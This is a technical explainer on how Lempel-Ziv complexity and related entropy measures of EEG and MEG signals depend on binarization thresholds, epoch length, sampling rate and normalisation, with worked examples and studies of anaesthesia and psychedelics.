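# How Lempel-Ziv and entropy estimates depend on preprocessing and on what is measured

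## What Lempel-Ziv complexity measures and why consciousness researchers use it

Lempel-Ziv complexity (LZ) counts the distinct patterns found when reading a string of symbols from left to right. The count is higher for irregular strings than for repetitive ones. Lempel and Ziv published the method in 1976 as a way to evaluate what their abstract calls the "complexity ('randomness')" of finite sequences. Later versions of the algorithm became the basis of zip compression. Scientists have since applied the count to DNA and heart rhythms, according to the online guide *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity*, and some early work on brain recordings used it to try to gauge the depth of anaesthesia.

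Consciousness researchers have a theoretical reason to measure how varied brain activity is. Every conscious scene differs from a huge number of others the same person could have had, and proponents of several theories infer that a conscious brain must be able to enter many different states. They call this differentiation, and pair it with integration, meaning that brain regions influence one another and the person experiences the scene as a whole. In 2013 Casali and colleagues based a test on this idea. They stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse, recorded the response at the scalp and computed its LZ. In that first application, a single cut-off separated conscious from unconscious subjects. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, then tried LZ without the pulse, on the activity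 the brain produces by itself. This activity is far easier to record, but they point out that LZ computed this way no longer reflects integration, only differentiation.

### From voltage to one number

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. Each electrode supplies one channel, a list of voltages taken hundreds of times a second. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of the same activity. To get from such a recording to a single LZ value, an analyst goes through roughly these steps:

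1. **Filter.** Remove frequencies that are of no interest or come from outside the brain, such as the 50 Hz hum of mains electricity.
2. **Reference.** Decide what to subtract from each channel, since a voltage is always a difference between two points. It may be one electrode, the average of all of them, or a weighted sum of the neighbours.
3. **Cut into epochs.** Divide the recording into stretches of a few seconds, each of which will give one value.
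4. **Binarize.** Turn each sample into 1 if it lies above a threshold, often the channel's mean or median, and into 0 otherwise. The voltages 3, −1, 4, 2 and −8 have a mean of 0 and become 10110.
5. **Count patterns.** Apply the Lempel-Ziv rule to the string of 0s and 1s.
6. **Normalise.** Divide the count by a reference value, because a longer string has more patterns whatever its character.

The analyst then averages over epochs. Everything before the fifth step is called preprocessing, which also includes resampling and removing artefacts, which are stretches of the recording in which the subject blinked, moved or clenched the jaw.

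### The parsing rule

The 1976 rule cuts a string into words from left to right. It extends each word symbol by symbol as long as the word matches a stretch of the string that starts further left, even if the two overlap. The first symbol that breaks the match completes the word, and the next word starts after it. LZ is the number of words.

Applied to 0001101001000101, the rule gives 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101.

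| Word | Part that copies earlier symbols | Symbol that breaks the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 001 | 00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 1000 | 100 | 0 |
| 101 | 101 | none, the string ends |

The count is 6. In the second word, the 00 at positions 2 and 3 overlaps the 00 it copies, at positions 1 and 2. The last word, 101, is not new because it already occurs at positions 5 to 7, but the string ends before any symbol differs from the earlier sequence. For this reason, the formal definition in *On the Distribution Function of the Complexity of Finite Sequences* exempts the last word from having to be new, and it still counts as one word.

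Nagarajan, Szczepanski and Wajnryb's *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv* describes the same procedure as building the string with copy and insert operations. For example, 001001001... splits into 0, 01 and a single copy that continues to the end of the string. The count is therefore 3, however long the string becomes.

Some papers that report "Lempel-Ziv complexity" instead use a 1978 variant, which keeps a dictionary of completed words and ends each new word as soon as it is not in the dictionary. This variant splits the string above into 7 words: 0 · 00 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101. With suitable scaling, both versions converge to the same quantity in long strings, but the online guide recommends the 1976 version because it converges faster.

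### Entropy rate and Ziv's theorem

That shared quantity is the entropy rate. Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty about a symbol, and in its simplest form it depends only on how often each symbol occurs: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each symbol. The strings 01010101 and 01110010 both have four 0s and four 1s, so both have an entropy of 1 bit per symbol, the maximum for a binary string. But a reader can guess the rest of 01010101 from its first few symbols, while 01110010 follows no such rule. The parsing gives three words for the first string (0 · 1 · 010101) and four for the second (0 · 1 · 110 · 010), a small difference at this length.

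The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol once one knows all earlier symbols, in bits per sample. Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation*, derive it from H(ℓ), the entropy of the words of length ℓ that occur in the string. The difference H(ℓ) − H(ℓ−1) is the uncertainty that remains about a symbol after one has read the ℓ−1 symbols before it, and the entropy rate h is the value this difference approaches as ℓ grows. In an endless 010101..., only the pairs 01 and 10 occur, equally often, so H(2) is 1 bit, the same as H(1), and the difference is 0. A fair coin produces all four pairs equally often, so H(2) is 2 bits and the difference is 1. According to the online guide, half the entropy rate is roughly the probability that the best possible guess about the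 next symbol is wrong, which gives 0 for the alternating string and 1/2 for the coin.

Ziv later proved how the number of words, c, relates to the entropy rate, h. For a string of length n from a source that is stationary (its statistics do not drift) and ergodic (any one long string from it is representative), c divided by n/log₂ n converges to h as n grows. A rough argument with coin tosses shows why. There are 1,024 possible runs of ten tosses, so after 1,024 tosses a copy will typically last for about ten symbols before it fails. Words are then about log₂ n symbols long, and a string of n symbols holds about n/log₂ n of them. A more predictable source produces fewer distinct runs, so copies last longer and the word count shrinks in proportion to h.

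This is why many papers divide the count by n/log₂ n. For the 16-symbol string above, the divisor is 16/4 = 4 and the result is 1.5, well over the limit of 1 bit per symbol, because the ratio has not converged in such a short string. Other papers divide by the LZ count of a randomly shuffled version of the string. The two methods give different results even for very long strings. Shuffling destroys the order but keeps the share of 0s and 1s, so the second ratio approaches the entropy rate divided by the single-symbol entropy. For a long string from a source that emits 1s independently 30 per cent of the time, the first method would give about 0.88 and the second 1.

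### Why white noise scores highest

An entropy rate is highest when past symbols don't help to predict the next one. White noise, a signal in which every sample is independent of the others, therefore has the highest LZ. Von Wegner, Wiemers and colleagues (2023) point out in *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* that, on this scale, electrical white noise is more complex than real brain activity, and randomly connected neurons are more complex than a brain. Many researchers dislike this use of the word "complexity" and prefer measures of "statistical complexity", which are low for both a crystal and a gas and peak somewhere between order and disorder. In *The entropic brain today*, Carhart-Harris (2026) similarly distinguishes type 1 complexity, which is highest for pure randomness, from type 2, which requires structure, and places LZ in the first type. He concedes that no measure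 of type 2 complexity yet tracks conscious states as reliably as type 1 measures do.

A rise in LZ means that the binarized signal has become less predictable. The brain may have gone through a wider range of states, or more noise from muscles or the amplifier may have reached the recording. Even the highest possible score doesn't prove that a string is random. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) shows that a short deterministic procedure can build a string with the maximum LZ for its length.

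Researchers disagree somewhat about how to interpret the number beyond this. Von Wegner and colleagues present LZ as a practical way to measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics*, call that view brittle in theory and of limited practical use. The reason, according to the online guide, is that the length of the shortest program can differ between machines by an arbitrarily large constant, which makes comparisons between finite strings nearly meaningless. Mediano and colleagues instead interpret LZ as an estimate of the entropy rate. That seems safer for brain data, but it relies on Ziv's theorem, which assumes stationarity, and no brain recording stays stationary for long. Carhart-Harris notes that LZ is poorly suited to drugs such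 as DMT, whose effects set in fast enough to change the character of the signal during the recording.

### One channel or many

A recording has many channels, but the parsing rule works on one string. In single-channel LZ, the analyst parses each channel separately and averages the results. In multichannel LZ, the analyst builds one long string from the first sample of every channel, then the second sample of every channel, and so on, and parses that string. For example, two channels reading 0110 and 1100 combine as 01 11 10 00, which gives the string 01111000.

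Single-channel LZ responds only to variety over time, while multichannel LZ also responds to differences between channels, as Schartner and colleagues showed with a simulation in the propofol paper. They started with 25 channels of 2,500 random binary samples each, which had a normalised multichannel LZ of 1, and replaced the channels one by one with copies of the first. Multichannel LZ fell steadily and was close to zero when all 25 were identical. Single-channel LZ would not have changed, because every channel was still fully random.

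### The findings at stake

The propofol study re-analysed recordings from an earlier experiment at the University of Liège. Seven healthy volunteers received propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, while 256 electrodes recorded their EEG at 1,000 samples a second. The recordings provided 20 minutes of data from each of four states, which the experimenters defined by behaviour: wakeful rest, mild sedation (slow responses to commands), loss of consciousness (no response to commands) and wakeful rest after recovery.

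Schartner and colleagues discarded bad channels and bad stretches by eye, filtered out interference at 50 and 100 Hz, and reduced the sampling rate to 250 samples a second. They then applied a surface Laplacian, which subtracts from each electrode a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours. This left 9 to 14 minutes of data per state, or about 60 ten-second epochs. From the 256 channels they picked 25, spread evenly over the scalp. For each channel they computed the amplitude envelope, which tracks the size of the oscillation over time, and binarized it at its own mean. They computed multichannel LZ on a string of 62,500 symbols per epoch and divided the result by the LZ of the same string after shuffling.

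LZ was higher in wakeful rest than under anaesthesia in all seven volunteers, and a single threshold separated the two states across all of them. In six volunteers the difference was large by the usual convention, meaning the averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart. Scores under mild sedation mostly fell in between, and their difference from wakeful rest was large in only four volunteers. Even under anaesthesia, scores were within 25 per cent of those for random input, so the whole effect occurs within a narrow range.

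The team also varied its own settings. Results were broadly the same with 5, 10, 50 or 100 channels, within each lobe of the brain alone, and for epochs from 0.2 to 20 seconds, although one volunteer showed a significant difference only from 2 seconds upwards. Restricting the frequency range did matter, since only one of the seven volunteers still had a large difference in the theta band (4–8 Hz), compared with six in the gamma band (30–70 Hz). The share of signal power between 1 and 4 Hz, a much simpler measure, distinguished wakefulness from anaesthesia about as well as LZ did. These checks are encouraging for a study of seven people, but the team changed only one setting at a time from a fixed starting point.

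Carhart-Harris also cites several studies in humans and other animals in which brain signals had lower entropy in deep non-REM sleep than in waking, and others in which entropy was higher in REM sleep, when people dream vividly, than in non-REM sleep. His review also covers disorders of consciousness, which are lasting conditions after brain injury such as unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and the minimally conscious state. Patients with these disorders have low brain entropy, which correlates with the severity of the diagnosis, and in one study that followed patients over time it rose as they recovered. In the review, Carhart-Harris defends his own "entropic brain" hypothesis, that brain entropy tracks the felt breadth of experience, and he pools results from quite different entropy measures. Schartner and colleagues mention an earlier study of patients' responses to sounds, which found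 the same correlation with diagnosis but no single threshold that worked across patients.

Psychedelics, by contrast, raise LZ above its normal waking level. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, compared drug and placebo in MEG recordings from 15 people on LSD, 19 on a low dose of ketamine and 14 on psilocybin. Both kinds of LZ rose significantly with LSD and ketamine. Most participants also had higher values on psilocybin, but the group difference was not significant. The increase was most consistent in single-channel LZ. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, found that low-dose ketamine made the spontaneous EEG of ten volunteers more diverse, but not their EEG response to a magnetic pulse. Ketamine is a useful case because it is an anaesthetic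 at larger doses. Carhart-Harris cites one study in rodents and one in cats in which LZ rose at low doses and fell once the dose was high enough to anaesthetise the animal. This reversal is hard to explain as a fixed chemical effect on the signal.

Mediano and colleagues also found the rise under LSD in 17 participants, but their recordings seem to come from the same experiment as the 2017 LSD data, so this is not an independent replication. They also found that LZ rose by 0.025 when people on placebo opened their eyes, about half of the 0.047 increase they attributed to LSD. Few people would say that opening the eyes raises the level of consciousness half as much as LSD does.

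What these teams computed under the name of LZ also differed from paper to paper.

| | Schartner and colleagues (2015) | Schartner and colleagues (2017) | Mediano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | EEG, scalp channels | MEG, reconstructed brain sources | MEG, reconstructed brain sources |
| Frequencies | broadband, mains hum removed | 1–30 Hz | below 100 Hz |
| Epoch | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
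| Binarized quantity | amplitude envelope | amplitude envelope | the signal itself |
| Divisor | shuffled string | shuffled string | n/log₂ n |

*Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, a 2025 MEG study, used the median as the threshold instead.

Much of the literature uses other entropy measures, which have their own settings. Sample entropy measures how often stretches of signal that are similar for a few samples differ at the next one. Permutation entropy uses only the rank order of samples within short runs and measures how evenly the possible orders occur. Multiscale entropy is sample entropy computed on successively coarser versions of the signal, made by averaging groups of neighbouring samples.

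All of these values tend to fall in deep sleep and anaesthesia, but they also depend on choices the analyst makes before comparing states. The findings may therefore partly reflect those choices rather than the brain.

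## Turning a continuous signal into symbols

Symbolization turns voltages into symbols. Its most common form, binarization, discards most of the information in the recording. In a ten-second epoch at 250 samples a second, 2,500 finely graded voltages become 2,500 zeros and ones. Each symbolization scheme keeps a different part of the signal, so two teams can run the same algorithm on the same recording and count patterns in quite different strings.

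### Mean or median

The simplest scheme compares each voltage with the mean or median of its channel. The two are close when the voltages spread evenly around their centre, but a few extreme samples pull the mean away. For example, the samples 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 20 have a median of 0.5, which gives 01010101. Their mean is 2.875, which gives 00000001 and loses the alternation in the first seven samples. The first string has three words (0 · 1 · 010101) and the second has two (0 · 0000001).

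If the threshold is the mean, an artefact of half a second can raise it above every ordinary sample in a long epoch, though a single bad sample can't. Suppose a ten-second epoch alternates between 0 and 1, apart from half a second at 20. The mean is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.5, so every ordinary sample becomes 0. An artefact moves the median much less. If 5 per cent of the samples are extremely high, the median shifts only to about the 53rd percentile of the others.

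However, the median always produces as many 1s as 0s. Nagarajan and colleagues note in *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* that this fixes the Shannon entropy of the symbols at 1 bit, so only their order can vary. For this reason, Mesa-Rodríguez, Estevez-Rams and Kantz (2025) prefer the mean in *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain*. They use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, and argue that brain regions really do differ in the share of time they spend above their baseline, a difference that the median erases.

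Dividing by the LZ of a shuffled copy largely cancels the effect of a change in the share of 1s, but dividing by n/log₂ n does not. A team that thresholds at the mean and divides by n/log₂ n could therefore report a fall in LZ only because the signal became spikier.

### The Hilbert amplitude

In the propofol study, Schartner and colleagues thresholded the amplitude envelope instead of the voltage, and many later studies of consciousness have done the same. To compute the envelope, the analyst first uses the Hilbert transform to make a copy of the signal with every frequency delayed by a quarter of its cycle. The analyst then squares the original and the copy, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is the size of the oscillation at each moment, regardless of where it is in its cycle.

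Thresholding the voltage of a clean sine wave gives a score close to the minimum, while thresholding its amplitude can give one close to the maximum. Sampled four times per cycle, the wave might read 0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87 and then repeat. Its mean and median are both 0, so thresholding the voltage gives 110011001100..., which parses into four words however long it continues (1 · 10 · 01 · 1001100...). The copy delayed by a quarter cycle reads −0.87, 0.5, 0.87, −0.5. At every sample the squares of the two values add up to 1, so the amplitude is always 1, and so is its mean. The slightest noise in the amplifier, or even rounding error in the computer, then determines whether each sample falls above or below the threshold, and the resulting string can be almost as irregular as white noise.

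The amplitude of real brain rhythms varies over time. The amplitude string records when the oscillation was stronger than usual, and the voltage string records when the signal crossed its midpoint. An alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) with steady timing but irregular bursts would therefore have a fairly orderly voltage string and a less orderly amplitude string.

The choice between mean and median matters less for the amplitude of noise-like signals. In Gaussian noise, the amplitude exceeds its mean about 46 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent that a median threshold gives. The gap widens when the signal has rare, strong bursts.

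*High-Density EEG in a Charles Bonnet Syndrome Patient*, a case report on a person with visual hallucinations, uses a hybrid method that compares the voltage itself with the mean of its Hilbert amplitude. For the sine wave above, that threshold is 1, higher than any of the four samples, so every symbol is 0. In a real recording, this method produces 1s only near the peaks of the larger waves.

| What the analyst compares | String for the sine wave | What the string keeps | What it discards |
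|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage with its mean or median | 11001100... | times at which the signal crosses its midpoint | size of the waves between crossings |
| Amplitude with its mean or median | noise decides | times of stronger and weaker oscillation | polarity, and the individual waves |
| Voltage with its mean amplitude | 00000000... | peaks of the larger waves | everything below those peaks |
| Each voltage with the one before (1 for a rise) | 10011001... | direction of change | size of change, and slow shifts in level |

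Papers call all these results LZ. For example, in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness across diverse regimes*, Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022) binarize the voltage at its median, so their values describe a different property of the EEG from those in the propofol study. Readers can compare the direction of the effects, but have no reason to expect the numbers to match.

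### More than two symbols

Using more levels reduces the loss of detail. The review *Examining electroencephalogram signatures of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a four-symbol scheme with boundaries at the median and the quartiles. However, more symbols require longer recordings. If a string is short relative to the size of its alphabet, most stretches occur only once and the word count approaches the length of the string, regardless of the signal. Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues use two symbols because their fMRI runs are short.

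The placement of the levels also matters. Some analysts divide the range between the lowest and highest samples into equal steps. For the signal 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 20, 16 equal steps are each 1.25 wide, so 0 and 1 receive the same symbol and the alternation disappears again. Quartiles would avoid this for the same reason that the median does.

Ordinal patterns record only the rank order of a few successive samples, without using levels. Two samples can rise or fall, three have six possible orders, and d samples have d! (d factorial). The signal above becomes rise, fall, rise, fall, rise, fall, rise, which omits the size of the last jump. Large artefacts and slow drift therefore have little effect, but a tiny wobble counts as much as a large wave.

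In *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches*, Zozor, Mateos and Lamberti (2013) apply the Lempel-Ziv rule to these patterns and call the result Lempel-Ziv permutation complexity. Permutation entropy uses the same patterns but depends only on how often each one occurs. With patterns of two samples, a strictly alternating signal and random noise are both half rises and half falls, so their permutation entropy is equal. Lempel-Ziv permutation complexity also depends on the order of the patterns, and is 3 for the alternating signal and high for the noise.

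Their paper also gives an example of a badly placed threshold. The logistic map is a simple formula, x → kx(1 − x), that settles into steady, repeating or chaotic behaviour depending on k. At k = 3.2 it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. Both values are above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5, which earlier authors had used, gives 1111... and hides the change from a steady value to an alternating one. A threshold of 2/3 reveals that change but misses the later ones, when the cycle length doubles again. Permutation complexity detected all of these changes, but only after the team treated differences smaller than 0.001 as ties.

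In another test, Zozor and colleagues joined 2,500 points of a three-variable chaotic signal to 2,500 points of noise and computed each measure in a moving window of 500 points. Ordinary LZ, with a threshold of 0.5, clearly separated the chaos from the noise when the three variables strongly influenced one another, but its values for the two overlapped when the influence was weak. Permutation complexity, computed from the rank order of the three variables at each moment, separated them in both cases.

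The team then tested both measures on an EEG of an epileptic seizure, recorded from one electrode on a 39-year-old woman. Ordinary LZ with 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels showed no change at any phase of the seizure. Permutation complexity changed at the onset, 80 seconds into the recording, and again at the later phases and at the end. The comparison was not quite fair to ordinary LZ, because the levels were equal steps across the range of each window. That arrangement is the most vulnerable to outliers, and the seizure produced very large voltages. The team didn't try a median threshold. One patient's recording also isn't enough to estimate how often ordinary LZ would miss a seizure.

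### Why a single threshold misses fast rhythms

In most EEG recordings, slow waves are larger than fast ones. If a slow wave with an amplitude of 10 carries a fast ripple with an amplitude of 1, the ripple can change a symbol only while the slow wave is within 1 of the threshold, which is about 6 per cent of the time.

Slow waves also limit how high LZ can go. A voltage string changes symbol only when the signal crosses its threshold. Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, use the simplest model of this, a string that switches symbol at each step with a fixed probability q. Its entropy rate is

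h = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This value is an upper limit for any other string with the same share of switches, because regular timing makes the switches easier to predict. At 250 samples a second, a signal that crosses its threshold 20 times a second, as a 10 Hz wave does, has q = 0.08 and an entropy rate of at most 0.40 bits per sample. A 1 Hz wave crosses twice a second, so its limit is 0.07 bits per sample. When slow waves grow large enough to hide the fast ones, crossings become rarer and LZ falls, even if the fast activity is unchanged.

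Montoya and colleagues found the same dependence in alpha-band EEG, which they binarized at the median. Across 1,632 trials from 51 people, LZ was lower when neighbouring samples were more alike.

Researchers have tried to correct for this by letting the threshold move with the slow waves. Ibáñez-Molina, Iglesias-Parro and colleagues (2015), in *Multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity for EEG measures*, showed that ordinary LZ neglects rapid EEG rhythms and replaced the single median with several thresholds at different time scales. They report that this characterised both simulated signals and recordings with eyes open and closed better than the ordinary measure did. The formula appears in a later paper from the group, Ibáñez-Molina, Lozano and colleagues (2018), in *EEG Multiscale Complexity in Schizophrenia During Picture Naming*. The threshold for each sample is the median of the w samples centred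 on it:

T(n) = median of x(n − (w−1)/2), ..., x(n), ..., x(n + (w−1)/2).

A sample at or above its own threshold becomes 1. The following twelve samples combine a slow drop with a fast alternation:

11, 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, −9, −11, −9, −11, −9, −11

The median of all twelve samples is 0, which gives 111111000000 and hides the alternation. With w = 3, the second sample has neighbours of 11 on both sides, so its threshold is 11 and it becomes 0. The ten samples with two neighbours give 0101110101. The alternation is visible in this string, and the slow drop appears only as a brief interruption in the middle.

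With a wider window, the string also reflects slower waves. Capturing a 1 Hz rhythm at 1,000 samples a second requires a window of at least 1,000 samples. Repeating the calculation for many widths gives a spectrum of LZ values, one per time scale.

In *Generalized multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity of cyclic alternating pattern during sleep* (2018), Yeh and Shi tested this method on simulated signals with different amounts of added white noise and objected that it still neglects rapid rhythms. This is probably because a moving threshold removes only the waves slower than its window. The faster waves stay in the signal, and the largest of them hides the others as before.

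Their generalised version smooths both the signal and the threshold, using two median filters of different widths. One filter removes slow activity and the other removes fast activity, so each complexity value describes a band of frequencies. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* applies this method at 20 time scales to children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder in which the waking EEG has large slow waves like those of deep sleep. A single threshold would be a poor choice for these children because the resulting symbols would mostly follow the slow waves. Frohlich and colleagues warn that mean and median thresholds may bias LZ towards low frequencies.

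Multiscale binarization makes the dependence on frequency explicit but does not remove it. The analyst has to choose the scales and decide what to conclude if LZ rises at some and falls at others.

### Per epoch, per channel or from a baseline

The symbols also depend on which stretch of data is used to set the threshold. Suppose one epoch contains the values 1, 3, 1, 3 and a later one contains 6, 8, 6, 8. If each epoch's own mean is its threshold, both become 0101. If the first epoch's mean of 2 is the threshold for both, the second becomes 1111, which reflects its higher level but loses the alternation.

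For scalp voltages, this is usually a reason to set the threshold per epoch, since slow drift often comes from sweat or a shifting electrode. *Informativeness of Auditory Stimuli Does Not Affect EEG Signal Diversity* also subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and removes any straight-line trend in each ten-second segment of each channel, before computing the amplitude and thresholding it at the mean.

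For the amplitude, a threshold computed from the epoch itself seems a better default than one from the waking baseline. Suppose the amplitude doubles under an anaesthetic, as it may when large slow waves appear. With the baseline threshold, most samples become 1 and LZ falls, even if the amplitude fluctuates in the same pattern as before. The fall would look like the usual effect of anaesthesia but would mostly reflect signal power. The argument for a baseline threshold is stronger for amplitude because the overall strength of brain activity may itself carry information about the subject's state, but power is easy to report separately.

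In a very short epoch, a slow wave can look like a steady climb. For example, a 0.5 Hz wave takes one second to rise from trough to peak, so a one-second epoch may contain only the rise, which becomes a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. Longer epochs avoid this but are more likely to include a change of state.

Each channel should nearly always have its own threshold. Electrodes differ in how strongly they pick up the brain's signal, so a shared amplitude threshold would turn the weakest channels into long runs of 0s. In multichannel LZ, these runs would lower the score regardless of how varied the brain activity was.

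### Is LZ indifferent to amplitude?

Binarizing a signal discards its amplitude, which can be useful. If an amplifier doubles every voltage, the mean or median used as the threshold doubles too, so the binary string stays the same. Differences in amplifier gain, or in how much each person's skull weakens the signal, therefore don't affect LZ, although they do change absolute power.

This protection covers only changes that affect the whole signal equally. If slow waves double in amplitude and fast waves do not, as roughly happens in deep sleep, the string changes. Amplifier noise also stays the same size when the brain's signal weakens, so a weak signal can have a higher LZ simply because it contains proportionally more noise.

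*Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'* (2013) argues that LZ can quantify both the frequency content of a signal and its amplitude modulation, meaning the rise and fall in the size of a wave over time. It disputes Aboy and colleagues' (2006) stronger claim that LZ does not reflect amplitude modulation. LZ clearly does reflect it in the Hilbert scheme, where the string records only the size of the oscillation.

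Binarization provides this protection but discards all variation that stays on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of zero, a voltage that swings between 1 and 20 produces the same run of 1s as one that stays at 5. Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this loss, but found that LZ in their binarized fMRI signals still rose and fell with an entropy measure computed without binarization.

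### Comparisons on the same recordings

For anaesthesia, the main result seems to hold when the threshold changes. Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, gave 30 healthy volunteers isoflurane for three hours and binarized the Hilbert amplitude of each EEG channel at its mean. Normalised LZ was 0.26 lower late in the anaesthesia than at baseline, and it returned to baseline just before the volunteers regained consciousness. The team repeated the analysis with other thresholds and found similar changes between states. The anaesthesia was deep, though, and an effect this large can persist across many variations in method, so the same check would be more informative for light sedation.

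The LSD findings offer a rougher comparison. LZ rose both when Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues thresholded the amplitude and when Mediano and colleagues thresholded the signal itself. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold because the two analyses also differed in other settings.

Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues report the most detailed comparison, although their data are fMRI rather than EEG. They analysed 360 brain regions in 153 people who performed four tasks, using a mean threshold, a median threshold and three levels. In every task, the mean and median thresholds classified the same regions as active. The team also measured structure, defined as how much LZ rises after one shuffles blocks of the string, and calculated whether each region had more or less of it than its LZ would predict. Across regions, the mean results correlated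 at 0.86 to 0.93 with the median results and at 0.62 to 0.79 with the three-level results.

These correlations are high, but they come from averages over 153 people, which hide a lot of noise. Agreement was also weaker for some of the regions that mattered most. In the movement task, nine motor and sensory regions had more structure than predicted with the mean threshold, but only six of them still did with the median.

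## Recording length and sampling rate

The string of 0s and 1s also depends on the number of samples in an epoch and the sampling rate. *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'* lists both, along with the threshold, as reasons for caution with LZ. LZ gives an inaccurate estimate of the source's entropy rate when there are too few samples, but more data from the same source reduces the error. Changing the sampling rate changes the entropy rate itself, so more data won't make results from different sampling rates agree.

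Downsampling from 1,000 to 250 samples a second shortens a ten-second epoch from 10,000 symbols to 2,500, which increases the error in the LZ estimate. It also puts the samples four times as far apart, which changes the quantity that LZ estimates.

### Errors from short strings

Short strings can easily exceed the usual divisor, n/log₂ n, which many papers treat as a maximum. The 16-symbol string parsed earlier, 0001101001000101, scored 6/4 = 1.5, which is fairly typical for its length. In *Dynamical Complexity of Short and Noisy Time Series*, Nagaraj and Balasubramanian (2016) scored every binary string of 4 to 16 symbols and found an average of 1.40 at 16 symbols.

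Aragón-Pérez and colleagues give an upper limit on the word count c that does hold for finite strings:

c < n / ((1 − ε) log₂ n), where ε = 2(1 + log₂ log₂ 2n) / log₂ n.

At a million symbols, ε is still 0.54, so the limit is about 2.2 times the usual divisor, n/log₂ n. In their plots, though, the count for a random string stays close to this divisor, well below the limit.

The bias can be much larger for regular strings. The parser has nothing to copy at the start of each epoch, so the first words are short whatever the source. These words make little difference to the count for a long irregular string, but they can be nearly all the words in a regular one. The string 010101... has an entropy rate of 0 and parses into three words at any length, so its score depends entirely on the divisor.

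| Symbols in the epoch | n/log₂ n | Score of 010101... |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 55.8 | 0.054 |
| 1,200 | 117 | 0.026 |
| 2,500 | 222 | 0.014 |
| 25,000 | 1,711 | 0.002 |

The last four lengths come from real studies. *Multidimensional EEG mechanisms and explainable prediction of responsiveness to posterior parietal HD-tDCS*, a study of patients with disorders of consciousness, used five-second epochs at 100 samples a second. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* used two seconds at 600 samples a second, and the propofol study used ten seconds at 250. *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects*, a trial in older people with depression, computed LZ on a single stretch of 100 seconds.

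Brain signals fall between coin flips and an alternating string in randomness, so simulations with intermediate entropy rates are more informative. Montoya and colleagues simulated strings that switch symbol at each step with a fixed probability, and found that LZ was consistently above the known entropy rate. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues tested the same kind of source and two others at lengths from 256 to 500,000 symbols. They report that LZ was almost indistinguishable from the true entropy rate for strings longer than 1,000 symbols, but they had rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which hides a constant offset. Without rescaling, the error was still shrinking as the strings grew longer.

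Both results make sense if LZ can rank sources correctly from recordings much shorter than it needs for an accurate value. Nagaraj and Balasubramanian found similar behavior in three chaotic systems, each run at several settings of known complexity. With the data coded into four symbols, LZ needed only 20 to 40 samples to rank the settings correctly, or 30 to 90 with added noise.

LZ converges more slowly when the source has a long memory. In simulated binary strings where each symbol is a noisy logical function of the q symbols before it, LZ approaches the true entropy rate quickly only if q is small. For larger q, it can take orders of magnitude more than 1,000 symbols. Brain signals usually have long memories, so the LZ of a few seconds of EEG is probably not an accurate estimate of the entropy rate in bits per sample. Methods that fit a linear model to the voltages can get close to the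 true rate with about 1,000 samples, but only if such a model describes the signal well.

The longer strings in multichannel LZ don't necessarily solve this problem. With 25 interleaved channels, the previous sample from the same channel is 25 symbols back, so the string is 25 times as long but dependencies within each channel also span 25 times as many symbols.

The bias can also be downwards. When Aragón-Pérez and colleagues drew 500,000 symbols at random from an alphabet of 28,256, the LZ estimate was only 55 to 80 per cent of the true entropy. Binary strings avoid this problem.

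Short strings also make individual values noisier. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues give a formula by Amigó and Kennel for the standard error of a normalised score s:

standard error = σ s^(3/2) / √(n log₂ n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the word lengths. With 2,500 symbols, a score of 1 and a σ of 2 symbols, the standard error is 0.012. Averaging over 60 independent epochs would reduce it to less than 0.002. The bias would stay the same, because every epoch has it.

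### Dividing by shuffled copies

*Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* divides the raw Lempel-Ziv count by n/log₂ n because the count depends strongly on string length. Dividing removes most of that dependence for irregular strings, but the alternating string's score still changes by a factor of 50 between 16 and 2,500 symbols. *EEG-Driven Prediction Model of Oxcarbazepine Treatment Outcomes*, a study of epilepsy treatment, describes the score as independent of length, but this does not hold for all strings.

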